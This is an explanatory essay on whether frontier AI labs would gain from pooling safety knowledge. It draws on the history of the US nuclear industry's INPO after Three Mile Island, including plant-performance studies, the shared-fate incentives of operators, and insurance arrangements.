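# Why leading AI labs may gain least from pooled safety knowledge

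## What is a pool of safety knowledge, and why might the best firms not need one?

A pool of safety knowledge is an arrangement in which firms in a hazardous industry share their incident records, known weaknesses, test methods and remedies with one another. The best-known example is in nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects reports of faults at nuclear plants and passes the lessons on to the others. An international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), followed the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Writers on AI policy have since asked whether the companies that build the most capable AI systems could do something similar.

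One doubt about the idea concerns the companies at the front of the field. The argument has four steps:

1. Weaker nuclear operators gained most from pooled experience, because they had most to learn.
2. Strong operators joined for another reason: an accident at any plant, however badly run, could ruin them all. This condition goes by the name of shared fate.
3. In AI, a few leading labs already hold most of the knowledge that a pool could contain.
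4. A knowledge pool alone therefore gives those labs little reason to join.

The conclusion applies only to a pool that offers nothing but knowledge, and it depends on an assumption missing from the four steps. Strong utilities had reason to help weak ones because an accident at another utility could close their own plants. If the same is true of AI labs, the leaders also have reason to help, however little they would learn themselves. The argument therefore has to assume that one lab's accident would do the others less harm, or that a lab can protect itself without teaching its rivals.

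### How one plant's fault becomes a lesson for the others

Utilities and equipment makers had tried to share operating experience since the first nuclear plants opened. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, under John Kemeny, called for a programme to assess that experience systematically, according to a British guide by the National Operating Experience and Learning Group (2015). The industry formed INPO in December 1979, according to Lochbaum's *Nuclear (Information) Power* (2016), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Joining INPO is voluntary, but every plant must obey the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO's founders believed that one accident could ruin every nuclear company, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

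INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982) describes how information about an event at one plant reached the rest of the industry. The process began with reports that the NRC already required utilities to file on certain events at their plants. Participating utilities mailed a copy of each report to INPO at the same time. The number of reports had grown from 900 in 1973 to about 5,000 a year, partly because there were more plants and partly because the reporting rules had become stricter.

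An INPO reviewer then compared each event with a list of warning signs. An event was significant if it involved two or more failures in redundant systems or two or more failures from a common cause, or if it unfolded in a way nobody would have expected. If the reviewer judged an event insignificant, a second reviewer looked at it independently, and INPO set the report aside only if both agreed. For a significant event, INPO posted an early notice on a computer network that linked the utilities.

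INPO then analysed events with the affected utility, and where necessary with the manufacturers, to establish what had gone wrong and what other plants might do about it. It estimated that 3 to 4 per cent of events, or 150 to 200 a year, would reach this stage. Where other plants needed to act, INPO sent out a Significant Operating Experience Report with recommendations, colour-coded red, yellow or green for urgency. Each utility decided for itself whether the recommendations applied to its plant and whether to change its equipment, procedures or training. During its regular evaluations of the utilities, INPO followed up on what they had done.

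In 1984, a fault in the backup pumps of pressurised-water reactors, the most common type of reactor, went through this system. These pumps send water to the steam generators when the main supply fails. They share piping with the main supply, and valves stop the hot main water from flowing back towards them. At several plants the valves leaked. In one case the NRC described, water at about 425°F (218°C) seeped back through three valves in a row, reached a pump where the pressure was lower, and flashed to steam. When the pump started, the steam kept it from building up pressure, so its instruments shut it off after 30 seconds. The fault could also spread, because the pumps shared piping and only one check valve kept the hot water from reaching the next pump. NRC's *Issue 93 Steam Binding Auxiliary Feedwater Pumps* lists 22 leaks of this kind, at six American reactors and one abroad.

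INPO sent a first notice in January 1984, about events at the Robinson and Farley plants, and in April it sent a report on an event at the Surry plant. The NRC later recounted that its analysts had concluded by July that the leak could probably occur in any pressurised-water reactor. A utility that had never seen the fault now knew to look for it. The pool was not especially quick, since the Cook plant had similar trouble in 1981 and 13 of the 22 events happened in 1983.

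Not every utility acted fully on the advice, either. NRC staff reviewed how utilities had responded to INPO's recommendations and objected that instructions to check the pipe temperature each shift would not last if workers weren't told why, or how to recover a pump. They proposed a bulletin asking every plant to write proper procedures. After that bulletin, according to NRC's *Followup on Steam Binding of Auxiliary Feedwater Pumps (AFW)*, no further leak disabled the pumps in this way. Because INPO's report and the bulletin came so close together, nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement.

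WANO shares experience across borders in much the same form. It expects members to carry out the recommendations in its most important reports, and when its peer review teams visit plants to examine them, they assess whether the changes have worked. It also issues short briefing sheets for crews to read just before a particular job.

### Why the pool needs a fence

Economists call a benefit a club good if members can share it without much reducing its value to one another and can exclude outsiders from it. Knowledge easily meets the first condition. The report on Surry was no less useful to one plant because every other plant had read it. Excluding outsiders takes effort. INPO, for example, allowed members and participants to copy its 1982 manual only for use inside their own companies. Lochbaum could cite the regulator's notices on problems such as faulty cables and cracked control rods,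 but none of INPO's reports on operating experience, which he said INPO guards closely.

Without that secrecy, the pooled reports would give nobody a reason to join, because a firm could read them without contributing anything of its own, paying dues or admitting inspectors. The knowledge would still make plants safer, and might do more good in public than in private, but it would be a public good. Some information about the leaking valves did become public. In the same month that INPO sent its members the first notice, the NRC issued an information notice about the events at Cook. A utility outside INPO could have learned from the NRC that such leaks happened, but it would have missed INPO's recommendations and its accounts of the other plants.

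Excluding non-members from warnings also puts members at risk when one firm's accident harms them all, because a utility that misses a warning is more likely to have such an accident. In NRC's *Use of INPO See-in Program (Generic Letter No. 82-04)* (1982), Darrell Eisenhut, the regulator's director of licensing, told utilities that the programme could reach its full potential only if all of them took part, both by supplying reports and by acting on the warnings. Exclusion does the most good when it persuades every firm to join. If some stay out anyway, the members have to choose between protecting the value of membership and warning the firms that most need the warnings.

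### From reactors to AI labs

If AI copied the nuclear system directly, labs would report incidents and weaknesses to a common body, which would analyse them, circulate remedies and send peer reviewers to check whether the labs had acted. Comparisons with nuclear technology are common in AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that use them and lists domestic safety regulation among four areas of application. It argues that a historical case can inform policy despite large technical differences, which critics often cite against the analogy. That is reasonable as long as somebody identifies the differences that matter. For a voluntary pool, the most important difference is probably in who would give knowledge and who would receive it.

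In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) make a case for learning from voluntary safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power, where they judge that industry consortia were key to improving safety. They draw four lessons from each industry and use them to make five recommendations for AI consortia and two for national regulators. The AI consortia they have in mind include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded body through which some leading developers share safety information, and the much larger US AI Safety Institute Consortium.

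Such bodies appeal to Simpson and colleagues partly because they can draw on the expertise and resources of the frontier firms. That is a better reason for the public to want a pool than for the frontier firms, who would be the donors. The evidence behind the eight lessons includes incident statistics and case histories, but an industry's accident record can improve a great deal while its best firms learn almost nothing. Simpson and colleagues also want voluntary initiatives to reduce risk without burdening firms excessively, and what counts as excessive depends partly on what each firm gets in return.

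A strong nuclear operator is one that runs its plants safely and reliably. A leader in AI is a lab whose models are at or near the highest measured capability, and it is not necessarily the safest lab. A laggard is a developer well behind the leaders in capability, safety knowledge or both. A small developer might trail badly in capability and still know more than anyone else about one kind of weakness. The comparison with nuclear power therefore depends on the labs with the most capable models also knowing the most about what can go wrong with them. That is plausible for hazards that arise only in the most capable models, since the labs that built them will normally notice those hazards first, but anyone may discover a hazard that all models share.

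### Who gains, and who joins

The four-step argument tends to merge three questions: which firms gain most from a pool, whether a leading firm gains anything, and whether it gains enough to join.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, describes nuclear power as an unusually effective case of self-regulation that raised "the floor (and bar)" for safety across the industry. If the bar rose as well as the floor, strong plants improved too, and only plant performance data can settle whether they improved more or less than weak ones. Even if weak plants improved far more, that would be little evidence about whether the strong ones benefited from pooling. A firm may gain a tenth of what its neighbour gains and still be much better off than it would be without the pool.

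The nuclear industry's history gives at least two reasons to think that even a strong firm gains from pooling. The first is that it saves labour. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required each utility to keep its staff informed of relevant events at its own and other plants, which meant sifting several thousand reports a year. The NRC endorsed INPO's network because it would spare utilities the large staffs they would otherwise need. The saving would have been greatest for a conscientious utility, which would otherwise have done the work properly. The second reason is that pooling gives better estimates of rare failures. Emergency diesel generators seldom fail, so one plant's records are a poor guide to how often they do. Lochbaum recounts that researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory studied the failure rate using ten years of INPO's pooled data. Plant owners use the same database for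 their own risk estimates. No operator could have assembled those figures alone, however well it ran its plants.

However, weaker plants often seem to have lacked the habit of acting on knowledge they already had. In Lochbaum's experience, very few of the regulator's notices described a fault for the first time. Most followed up on earlier ones, so an operator that had absorbed the earlier warnings would have found little new in the later notices. The National Operating Experience and Learning Group similarly observes that many investigations, perhaps all, find that the event could have been prevented by using earlier experience from elsewhere. INPO also pushed plants to act on what they knew, through evaluations and peer pressure, so weak plants' gains from INPO may not all have come from pooled knowledge. An AI body that copied only the exchange of reports might help weaker labs less than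 the nuclear record suggests.

A leader may decline to join a pool even if it would gain something. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pool saves a laggard 100 a year in expected losses and a leader 10. The leader would join if membership cost it 4 a year but not if it cost 15, even though the pool would teach it something. For AI labs, the drawbacks of joining go beyond staff time. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes intense commercial pressure on the labs and warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter them from cooperating on safety even where the benefit is demonstrable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* adds that fear of competitive disadvantage can quickly erode the value of sharing. A lab can weigh against these drawbacks only the benefits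 it would lose by staying out, which exclude published research and public incident reports because it can read those without joining.

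## Did the weaker nuclear plants gain most?

After Three Mile Island, the American plants with the worst records improved most in absolute terms. They cut their unplanned shutdowns by more than the best plants did, and in later decades they gained more output. Relative to each group's starting point, the difference is smaller for shutdowns and disappears for output. It is also very hard to tell how much of the improvement came from pooling, because every American utility with a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, and the NRC tightened its oversight of all of them at about the same time.

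### Unplanned shutdowns before and after the accident

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) provide the best plant-by-plant evidence in *Learning by Accident*. They followed 47 plants from 1976 to 1991, including every American plant above 200 megawatts that had entered commercial operation before 1976. They compared three periods: 1976–79, before the reforms that followed the accident; 1980–85, while the industry and the NRC were introducing them; and 1986–91.

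They measured the risk of an unplanned outage, when a reactor stops unexpectedly, usually because a component has failed or an operator has made a mistake. More than 70 per cent of these outages began with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to halt the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power puts extreme mechanical and thermal loads on the equipment, which can cause a second failure. It also depends on safety systems that may fail. A plant with fewer unplanned outages is therefore in danger less often.

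Simply counting outages would have been misleading. Reactors spent more time out of service after the accident, and a reactor that is already off cannot stop unexpectedly. David and colleagues therefore timed each run from a restart to the next stop, which gave them 5,349 runs, and estimated the risk of an unplanned stop on a given day for a reactor that was still running. Statisticians call this a hazard model. It assumes that the risk follows the same curve at every plant as the days since restart go by, and that each plant in each period multiplies the curve by a number of its own:

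risk on day *t* = common curve at day *t* × the plant's multiplier for that period × an adjustment for maintenance and age

The adjustment accounts for the time since the last refuelling, the length of the previous outage and the problems common in a plant's first year. A run that ended in a planned stop counts only as evidence that the reactor lasted that long without an unplanned one. David and colleagues set the average multiplier for 1976–79 at 1, so a plant with a multiplier of 2 had twice the average risk of an unplanned stop on a comparable day.

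By 1980–85 the average had fallen to 0.80 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.87), and by 1986–91 to 0.51 (0.46 to 0.56). Risk fell by a statistically significant amount at 27 plants and rose significantly at none.

Risk fell most at the plants where it had been highest. David and colleagues found significant improvements at 12 of the 15 plants with the highest initial risk, but at only three of the 15 with the lowest. Risk at Palisades in Michigan, the riskiest plant in the sample, fell from 2.13 to 0.89. At Point Beach 2 in Wisconsin, which had the second-lowest risk, it fell from 0.27 to 0.16. The absolute drop at Palisades was about 11 times as large.

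In proportional terms, however, the difference is much smaller. Palisades cut its risk by 58 per cent and Point Beach 2 by 41 per cent. Both plants are fairly typical of their groups. The median reduction is a little under 60 per cent among the 15 riskiest plants (leaving out one that did not run after 1985) and about 40 per cent among the 15 least risky.

The significance tests also exaggerate the contrast. A plant that seldom stops has few outages to count, so its risk is hard to estimate. For Point Beach 2 before the accident, the confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.53. A reduction of two-fifths is hard to distinguish from chance at such a plant and much easier to detect at one like Palisades. The lack of significant improvement at most of the low-risk plants is therefore weak evidence that they did not improve.

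The financial figures are clearer evidence that the weaker plants gained more. The 27 plants with significant improvements, mostly those with high or middling initial risk, together lost 125 fewer days of operation a year to unplanned outages. David and colleagues valued that at $48 million a year in replacement power. At the 19 plants with no significant change, losses from unplanned outages rose, even though some of those plants may have been stopping less often.

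### Output since the 1970s

A longer series comes from the trade magazine *Nuclear News*, which regularly surveys how much electricity American reactors produce. It uses the capacity factor, which is a reactor's actual output over a period divided by what it would have produced at full rated power throughout. Blake (2013) gives the top and bottom quartiles for successive three-year periods, meaning the cutoffs that a quarter of reactors scored above and a quarter scored below, respectively.

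| Period | Top quartile (%) | Bottom quartile (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–79 | 70.54 | 60.09 | 10.45 |
| 1983–85 | 69.64 | 48.72 | 20.92 |
| 1989–91 | 78.82 | 59.28 | 19.54 |
| 1995–97 | 86.66 | 72.07 | 14.59 |
| 1998–2000 | 91.06 | 81.42 | 9.64 |
| 2007–09 | 93.47 | 87.94 | 5.53 |
| 2010–12 | 92.59 | 85.71 | 6.88 |

Between 1983–85 and 2007–09, the bottom boundary rose by 39 points and the top one by 24, so the gap shrank from about 21 points to under 6. How strongly this supports the view that weak plants gained most depends a lot on the starting date. The gap had doubled between 1977–79 and 1983–85, during INPO's first six years, because the bottom boundary fell by 11 points. It did not drop below its pre-accident width until 1998–2000, and more than half of the narrowing since 1983–85 came after 1995–97, so if pooled experience was the main cause, it took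 a long time to work.

The weaker reactors were producing less in the early 1980s, even though the average risk of an unplanned outage had already fallen by a fifth. This is probably because long shutdowns for repairs and modifications reduce output without adding many unplanned outages. Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama is an extreme case. It had the fourth-highest outage risk before the accident, and its owner kept it shut from 1985 to 2007. David and colleagues could give no figure for it after 1985 because it was shut, while *Nuclear News* kept counting it, with zero output.

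The ceiling on capacity factors also explains a good deal of the narrowing. A capacity factor can't go much above 100 per cent. (Blake lists two reactors slightly above it, but suspects that their official ratings are too low.) The practical limit is lower, because most reactors have to stop for refuelling. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, puts the length of an American refuelling outage at 33 days in 2017. One such stop every 18 months, a common interval, removes about 6 per cent of possible output. A reactor at the top boundary in 1983–85 had at most 30 points to gain, so it could not have matched the 39-point rise at the bottom, however much its operators learned.

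A fairer comparison is the share of lost output that each group recovered. At the top boundary, the shortfall from 100 per cent fell from 30.4 points to 6.5, a reduction of 79 per cent. At the bottom, it fell from 51.3 points to 12.1, a reduction of 76 per cent. By this measure, the strong reactors improved as much as the weak ones.

### Luck, closures and changing places

Some of the extra improvement at the worst plants was probably regression to the mean. A plant with an unusually bad few years has often been unlucky as well as badly run, so it will tend to do better afterwards even if nobody changes anything. An unusually good plant will tend to do worse. David and colleagues thought this explanation highly implausible, because the plants with exceptionally low risk stayed remarkably stable instead of rising towards the average.

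That reply isn't entirely convincing. Risk across the industry fell by about half, so a plant that had looked low-risk through luck need not have got worse after the accident. It might only have improved less than the others, as the low-risk plants did. Estimated risk rose at just three plants, Oyster Creek, Nine Mile Point 1 and Three Mile Island 1, and all three had been among the six with the lowest risk before the accident. None of the increases was statistically significant, but regression to the mean would produce this pattern.

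There are better reasons to think luck was not the main cause. One is that the initial estimates rest on a fair amount of data, about 30 unplanned outages per plant in 1976–79. Another is the similarity between reactors on the same site. In ten of the sample's 11 sets of reactors that shared a site and an operator, David and colleagues found no significant difference in the level of risk or how it changed. Both Point Beach reactors were near the safe end of the ranking, and both Zion reactors were near the risky end. If a plant's position had been mostly luck, neighbouring reactors would have been scattered through the ranking. Some of the similarity must come from shared designs, but David and colleagues also saw it as a sign that management quality mattered.

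The *Nuclear News* quartiles also do not follow the same reactors over time. In *U.S. capacity factors* (Blake, 2008), the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin ranked 102nd out of 104 for 2005–07, with a capacity factor of 75.2 per cent. For 2010–12 it ranked 19th, with 93.4 per cent. Point Beach 2, which had one of the best records in the 1970s, ranked 87th for 2010–12, six places below Palisades. A rise in the lowest quartile boundary shows that poor performance became less severe, but not that the reactors that were weak in 1983 had caught up.

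The series excludes reactors that had closed by the end of 2012. This could make the record look better than it was, since a weak plant that never recovered is more likely to have closed. Blake found that the effect is small. Including the closed reactors would move a quartile by more than two points in only two periods, lowering the bottom quartile to 57.1 per cent in 1989–91 and to 68.2 per cent in 1995–97. New reactors may have mattered more. The series covers 60 reactors in 1983–85 and 104 in 2007–09, so more than two-fifths of the later group were not in the earlier one.

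### Good performance and safety

A capacity factor mainly measures productivity. It falls when an operator stops a reactor to deal with a safety problem, and it may rise for a while if the operator puts off the repair. The refuelling schedule also affects it, and Blake notes that one extra refuelling may fully explain a difference of five points between two periods. A high figure doesn't rule out hidden damage. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was out of service for years after the discovery of extensive erosion in the head of its reactor vessel, and erosion of that kind may not reduce output before it is found.

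Unplanned outages are a closer measure of safety, though operators might in principle avoid them by keeping a reactor running through abnormal conditions. David and colleagues doubted that this had happened in the United States. Reactors there shut down automatically when certain readings go out of bounds, and from 1984 the NRC required utilities to report every event that called on the main safety systems. Better instruments let some plants set less cautious shutdown limits. This prevented some unnecessary scrams (emergency shutdowns), which also improved safety because every scram carries some risk.

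More seriously, a low outage rate is a poor guide to the risk of rare, severe accidents. Before the accident, the reactor with the lowest outage risk in the sample, at 0.25, was Three Mile Island 1, which stood next to the one that melted down. It had the same cooling-system valve flaw that played a major part in the accident, but the flaw had not caused frequent outages. Its owner, General Public Utilities, had two reactors in the sample, both among the six with the lowest risk.

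In 1978, a ranking by unplanned outages would have placed the owner of Three Mile Island among the best utilities. A pool that drew lessons only from the plants with the best running records would have relied on that company. This weakens the assumption that strong operators had little to learn, because a plant could run smoothly while its operators knew nothing about the fault that would later matter most.

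### How much of the improvement was due to INPO?

David and colleagues say their results cannot settle how much the safety reforms contributed, but they give two reasons to think the reforms mattered a good deal. The first is timing. Plants usually improve quickly when they are new and more slowly after about ten years. These plants improved faster after 1985, when most were entering or already in their second decade. That fits reforms that took years to complete, such as the spread of full-scale control-room simulators. American utilities had 12 of these simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988.

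Their other reason is that the largest reductions came at the worst plants, where INPO and the NRC could be expected to concentrate their efforts. Such plants might have been able to cut scrams cheaply by adopting maintenance and operating methods already in use at better ones. A pool would have to work this way for its weak members to gain most, but David and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation and did not test it. They give the NRC at least as much credit. It increased inspections after the accident, demanded more detailed reports, and in the late 1980s forced several plants it judged unsafe to close for years at a time. Owners of poorly performing plants therefore had a strong reason to improve, regardless of what they learned from INPO.

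Besides sharing reports and evaluations, INPO accredited training programmes and helped utilities fix recurring faults. Between 1979 and 1989 the industry's training staff grew eightfold, while the number of operating plants grew by 66 per cent. Better-trained operators may have prevented outages even if nobody had learned from another plant's accident.

Separating these causes would require similar plants that faced the same regulator but stayed out of INPO, and there were none. Comparisons with other countries are a poor substitute, but they suggest that some improvement would have come anyway. Benson observes that nuclear plants worldwide have become more reliable since the 1970s. He also describes a 1993 comparison in which Lester and McCabe attributed France's better reliability at the time to its standardised reactors and single national operator, which made it easier to carry lessons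 between sites. In 2009–18, however, American reactors were available 92 per cent of the time and French ones 73 per cent. The two countries differ in many ways, but having a single operator, with no rivals to keep secrets from, was not enough to keep France ahead.

In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) simulated how information passes between INPO and the industry, and linked this to an existing model of a nuclear utility to represent what the utility learned. Such a simulation can show how shared reports might improve a plant's performance over time. But its results depend on assumptions about how readily plants learn, so it can't replace a comparison with plants that had no access to the reports.

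Researchers do have a comparison group for one rival explanation, changes of ownership. From the late 1990s many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers. Under the old system, a utility's profit depended mainly on the capital it had invested and much less on how well it ran its plants. An independent producer kept the income from any extra output. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating performance, mostly because outages became shorter. *Nuclear News* readers would have seen that increase in the capacity factors. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019), a later replication, confirmed the finding on output.

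Utilities sold no reactors before 1999, so the sales cannot explain the fall in unplanned outages up to 1991 or the narrowing of the output gap up to 1995–97. They may explain part of the later changes. How much the sales narrowed the gap depends on whether weaker reactors were more likely to be sold or gained more when sold, and the average gain of 10 per cent does not show whether either was true.

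When the plant sales began, the whole industry had had access to INPO's reports for nearly two decades, yet plants still improved sizeably under owners with more to gain. Access to other plants' experience had evidently not been enough to make utilities run their reactors as well as they could, at least in terms of output.

In some cases a stronger operator took charge directly. Exelon, which ran reactors at many sites, operated the three at Salem and Hope Creek in New Jersey under contract ahead of a planned merger with their owner. Their capacity factors rose by between 7.8 and 9.7 points from 2002–04 to 2005–07, and Blake credits Exelon's management. Improvement took longer at Kewaunee, which Dominion took over in 2005 after a long outage. The plant kept losing time to faults such as a leaking water pipe before it rose into the top quarter. Having a stronger operator run the plant, as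 at Salem and Hope Creek, is much more help than a weak operator can get from pooled reports.

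## Why did strong nuclear operators take part?

Strong operators had good reason to fear an accident at another company's plant, and they gave up little by helping its owner. After the Three Mile Island accident, investors marked down nuclear utilities that were not involved, and regulators delayed their new reactors. However, a healthy utility's losses seem to have been fairly small, and some of the companies that organised the pool may also have had much to learn from it.

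### The hostage argument

Joseph Rees gave the best-known statement of shared fate in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), an account of how American nuclear safety changed after the accident. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, Rees argued that industry leaders changed their behavior because they believed a disaster at one plant would seriously damage the whole industry.

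Utility executives gave much the same reason. Fox recalled three decades later that Bill Lee, the president of Duke Power in North Carolina, had warned that another major accident would be ruinous and that the industry was only as strong as its weakest link. A member of INPO's leadership told the NRC that by May 1979 many in the industry had seen the need for "a mechanism to help each other focus on safety". In 2010 Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, which owned the Cook plant in Michigan, said, "The industry knows we sink or swim together" (quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*).

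Morris was recommending INPO as a model for oil companies after the Deepwater Horizon spill, so he had reason to present it favorably. Executives' behavior in private is better evidence. INPO ranks the plants in a closed session at its annual conference for chief executives. Executives must also attend a meeting on its plant evaluations, where those with poor plants answer to their peers. The head of a well-run utility would have little reason to spend time on other companies' failings unless those failings could hurt his own company.

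Shared fate explains why a strong utility would want INPO to exist, but does not fully explain why it would join. If INPO made the weak plants safer, every utility would benefit, including those that didn't join or pay. The organisers seem to have understood this. According to a planning note from the summer of 1979 in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files, they still had to convince about 250 chief executives that INPO would be useful. They were also exploring a mutual insurance plan for the extraordinary costs of an accident, which they expected to open only to utilities that took part in INPO.

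### How one accident reached every operator

An accident at one nuclear plant hurt other operators partly through public opinion. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) reports that Americans polled after Three Mile Island thought such an accident could happen again. The Chernobyl reactor had a very different design from American ones, yet 58 per cent of respondents to an ABC News survey said it had made them more fearful of a similar accident in the United States (Aktar, 2005). When people judge nuclear power as a whole, they give a careful operator little credit for its own safety record.

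Regulation affected utilities more directly. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) reports that utilities cancelled several proposed plants, while regulators tightened safety rules and took longer to certify completed plants. A finished reactor earns nothing until it is licensed, but its owner still has to pay interest on the money borrowed to build it. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, complained to the NRC that the agency's inertia since the accident "continues to hold hostage" other companies' construction permits and operating licences.

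Borrowing also became more expensive. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, measured the extra return that investors demand for holding a riskier bond. This premium rose for electric utilities in general, and Aktar reports that it rose much more for those with nuclear plants.

The effect on share prices is less certain. According to Aktar, Bowen and colleagues followed 83 utilities and found an average loss of 4 per cent by the end of the fifth week. Companies with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power lost 6.6 per cent. Those with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which had also supplied Three Mile Island, lost only slightly more, at 6.9 per cent. Investors therefore seem to have feared a general reaction against nuclear power more than a flaw in one maker's reactors.

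Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, found no lasting loss outside the company that owned the plant. They compared 17 utilities that operated nuclear plants with 28 that had no nuclear investment, over the 60 weeks before and after the accident. They used the earlier period to estimate how each group's shares normally moved with the stock market, then added up the weekly differences between actual and expected returns. For General Public Utilities, the owner of Three Mile Island, the total reached minus 121.6 per cent after a year. (A sum of weekly returns can fall below minus 100 per cent, even though a share can't lose more than its full value.) For both groups of other utilities, the total fluctuated around zero.

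The loss may have been real but brief, which would reconcile the two studies. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* (Linke and Zumwalt, 1980) found that nuclear utilities' shares fell quickly after the accident but were again moving in step with those of other utilities within six to eight weeks. A measurement at five weeks would have recorded the shares near their lowest point.

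The longer study could also have missed a lasting loss. After the accident, the weekly returns of the nuclear group had a standard deviation of about 2 per cent. Chance could easily move a 60-week total by 15 per cent in either direction, so a permanent loss of 6 or 7 per cent might not have been visible. Chen and colleagues also tried a second method that allowed for changes in how closely the shares followed the market. It detected no statistically significant loss even at General Public Utilities, whose shares had lost half their value and which had told its stockholders that it faced bankruptcy without government help. The second method's results are therefore weak evidence against smaller losses.

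Some utilities also lost more than others. Aktar studied 88 utilities over the four trading days from the accident and estimated how much various characteristics added to a company's loss. Each additional ten percentage points of capacity in nuclear power was associated with a further loss of about half a percentage point. Having reactors under construction added 1.4 points, and existing trouble with the NRC added 2.6. By these estimates, a utility with 40 per cent of its capacity in nuclear power lost about 2 per cent because of its reactors if it was in good standing with the NRC, and more than twice as much if it wasn't.

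The same pattern appeared after Chernobyl. The 99 utilities in Aktar's sample lost 2.1 per cent of their value in three days, or more than $7 billion between them. Those already in trouble with regulators lost 5.6 per cent, and the loss at companies with no nuclear capacity was too small to distinguish from chance. Trouble with regulators is only a rough sign of a badly run plant, since Aktar also counted disputes over licences and electricity rates. Even so, the strongest operators seem to have had less to fear from a distant accident than the weakest.

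### Paying for another company's accident

Federal law makes reactor owners share some of the cost of one another's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation to the public after a nuclear accident, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) explains how it works. The owners of each site buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If claims exceed that amount, every reactor owner in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments, called retrospective premiums because they fall due only after an accident, could raise about $15 billion from the 95 reactors in the scheme.

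Suppose an accident led to claims of $2.4 billion. The insurers would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would split the remaining $1.9 billion, at $20 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe $400 million, even if it had no connection with the plant. Because the bill depends only on how many reactors a company has, a large, excellent fleet would pay more than a small, poor one. If claims went beyond the $15 billion, each owner could owe up to another 5 per cent, or $7.9 million per reactor, and Congress would then have to consider further relief.

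These premiums can't have been an important motive for founding INPO. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, roughly half of the $140 million of private cover then available, so other utilities paid nothing. The industry's potential liability was also much smaller then. Aktar puts the total at $665 million before Chernobyl and $7 billion in 1987. Private insurance covered about $160 million of the $665 million, leaving roughly $5 million for each of the hundred or so reactors. The law therefore gave strong operators a much better reason to keep supporting INPO in the late 1980s than to set it up.

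Price-Anderson doesn't cover cleanup of the damaged plant itself, which cost around $1 billion at Three Mile Island. After that accident, the NRC began to require separate insurance for cleanup, currently at least $1.06 billion per site, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited sells it. E&E News reports that insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. A utility that ignored INPO might therefore pay higher premiums long before any accident.

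### Why help the weakest plant?

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the name "weakest-link" to collective benefits whose level depends on whoever contributes least. His example was an island where each landowner builds a section of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so the protection everyone gets is:

protection = min(*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ)

where *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the heights of the sections. An owner whose section is already higher than a neighbour's gains nothing by raising it further. If he wants more protection, he has to help the neighbour with the lowest wall.

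Nuclear safety only approximates this, because a well-run plant can also have an accident. But helping the worst operator can still reduce the total risk more than improving all the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year and a tenth has a 1 in 500 chance. The chance of an accident somewhere is about 29 in 10,000, and the tenth reactor accounts for 20 of those 29. If the nine good operators halved their own risk, the total would fall only to 24.5 in 10,000. Halving the risk at the tenth would reduce it to 19, and would probably be easier, since its operator could copy methods the others already use.

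Whether a strong operator will pay for this help depends on its own share of the damage. If an accident at the tenth reactor would cost each of the other nine owners $500 million, halving the risk there is worth $500,000 a year to each of them. If the help costs $2 million a year, none of them will provide it alone. Together they would gain $4.5 million a year, so all nine would benefit if they split the cost.

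INPO gave strong operators a way to press weaker ones to improve. It evaluates each American plant every two years, sending a team that includes experienced staff from other plants to spend two weeks on site. The owner must then explain in writing how it will deal with the problems the team found. Without this follow-up, a weak operator might count on free help and spend less on safety itself. INPO's confidential rankings add to the pressure to improve.

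### Why sharing was cheap

A strong utility gave away very little of commercial value when it helped a weak one. Until the 1990s, most American utilities were local monopolies, and state commissions set their prices largely based on their costs. If Duke's engineers had shown American Electric Power how to prevent shutdowns at Cook, Duke would not have lost any customers in the Carolinas.

The remaining drawbacks were mostly staff time and embarrassment, and INPO limited the embarrassment by keeping its evaluations private. Because these drawbacks were small, even a modest fear of an accident at another company could make taking part worthwhile.

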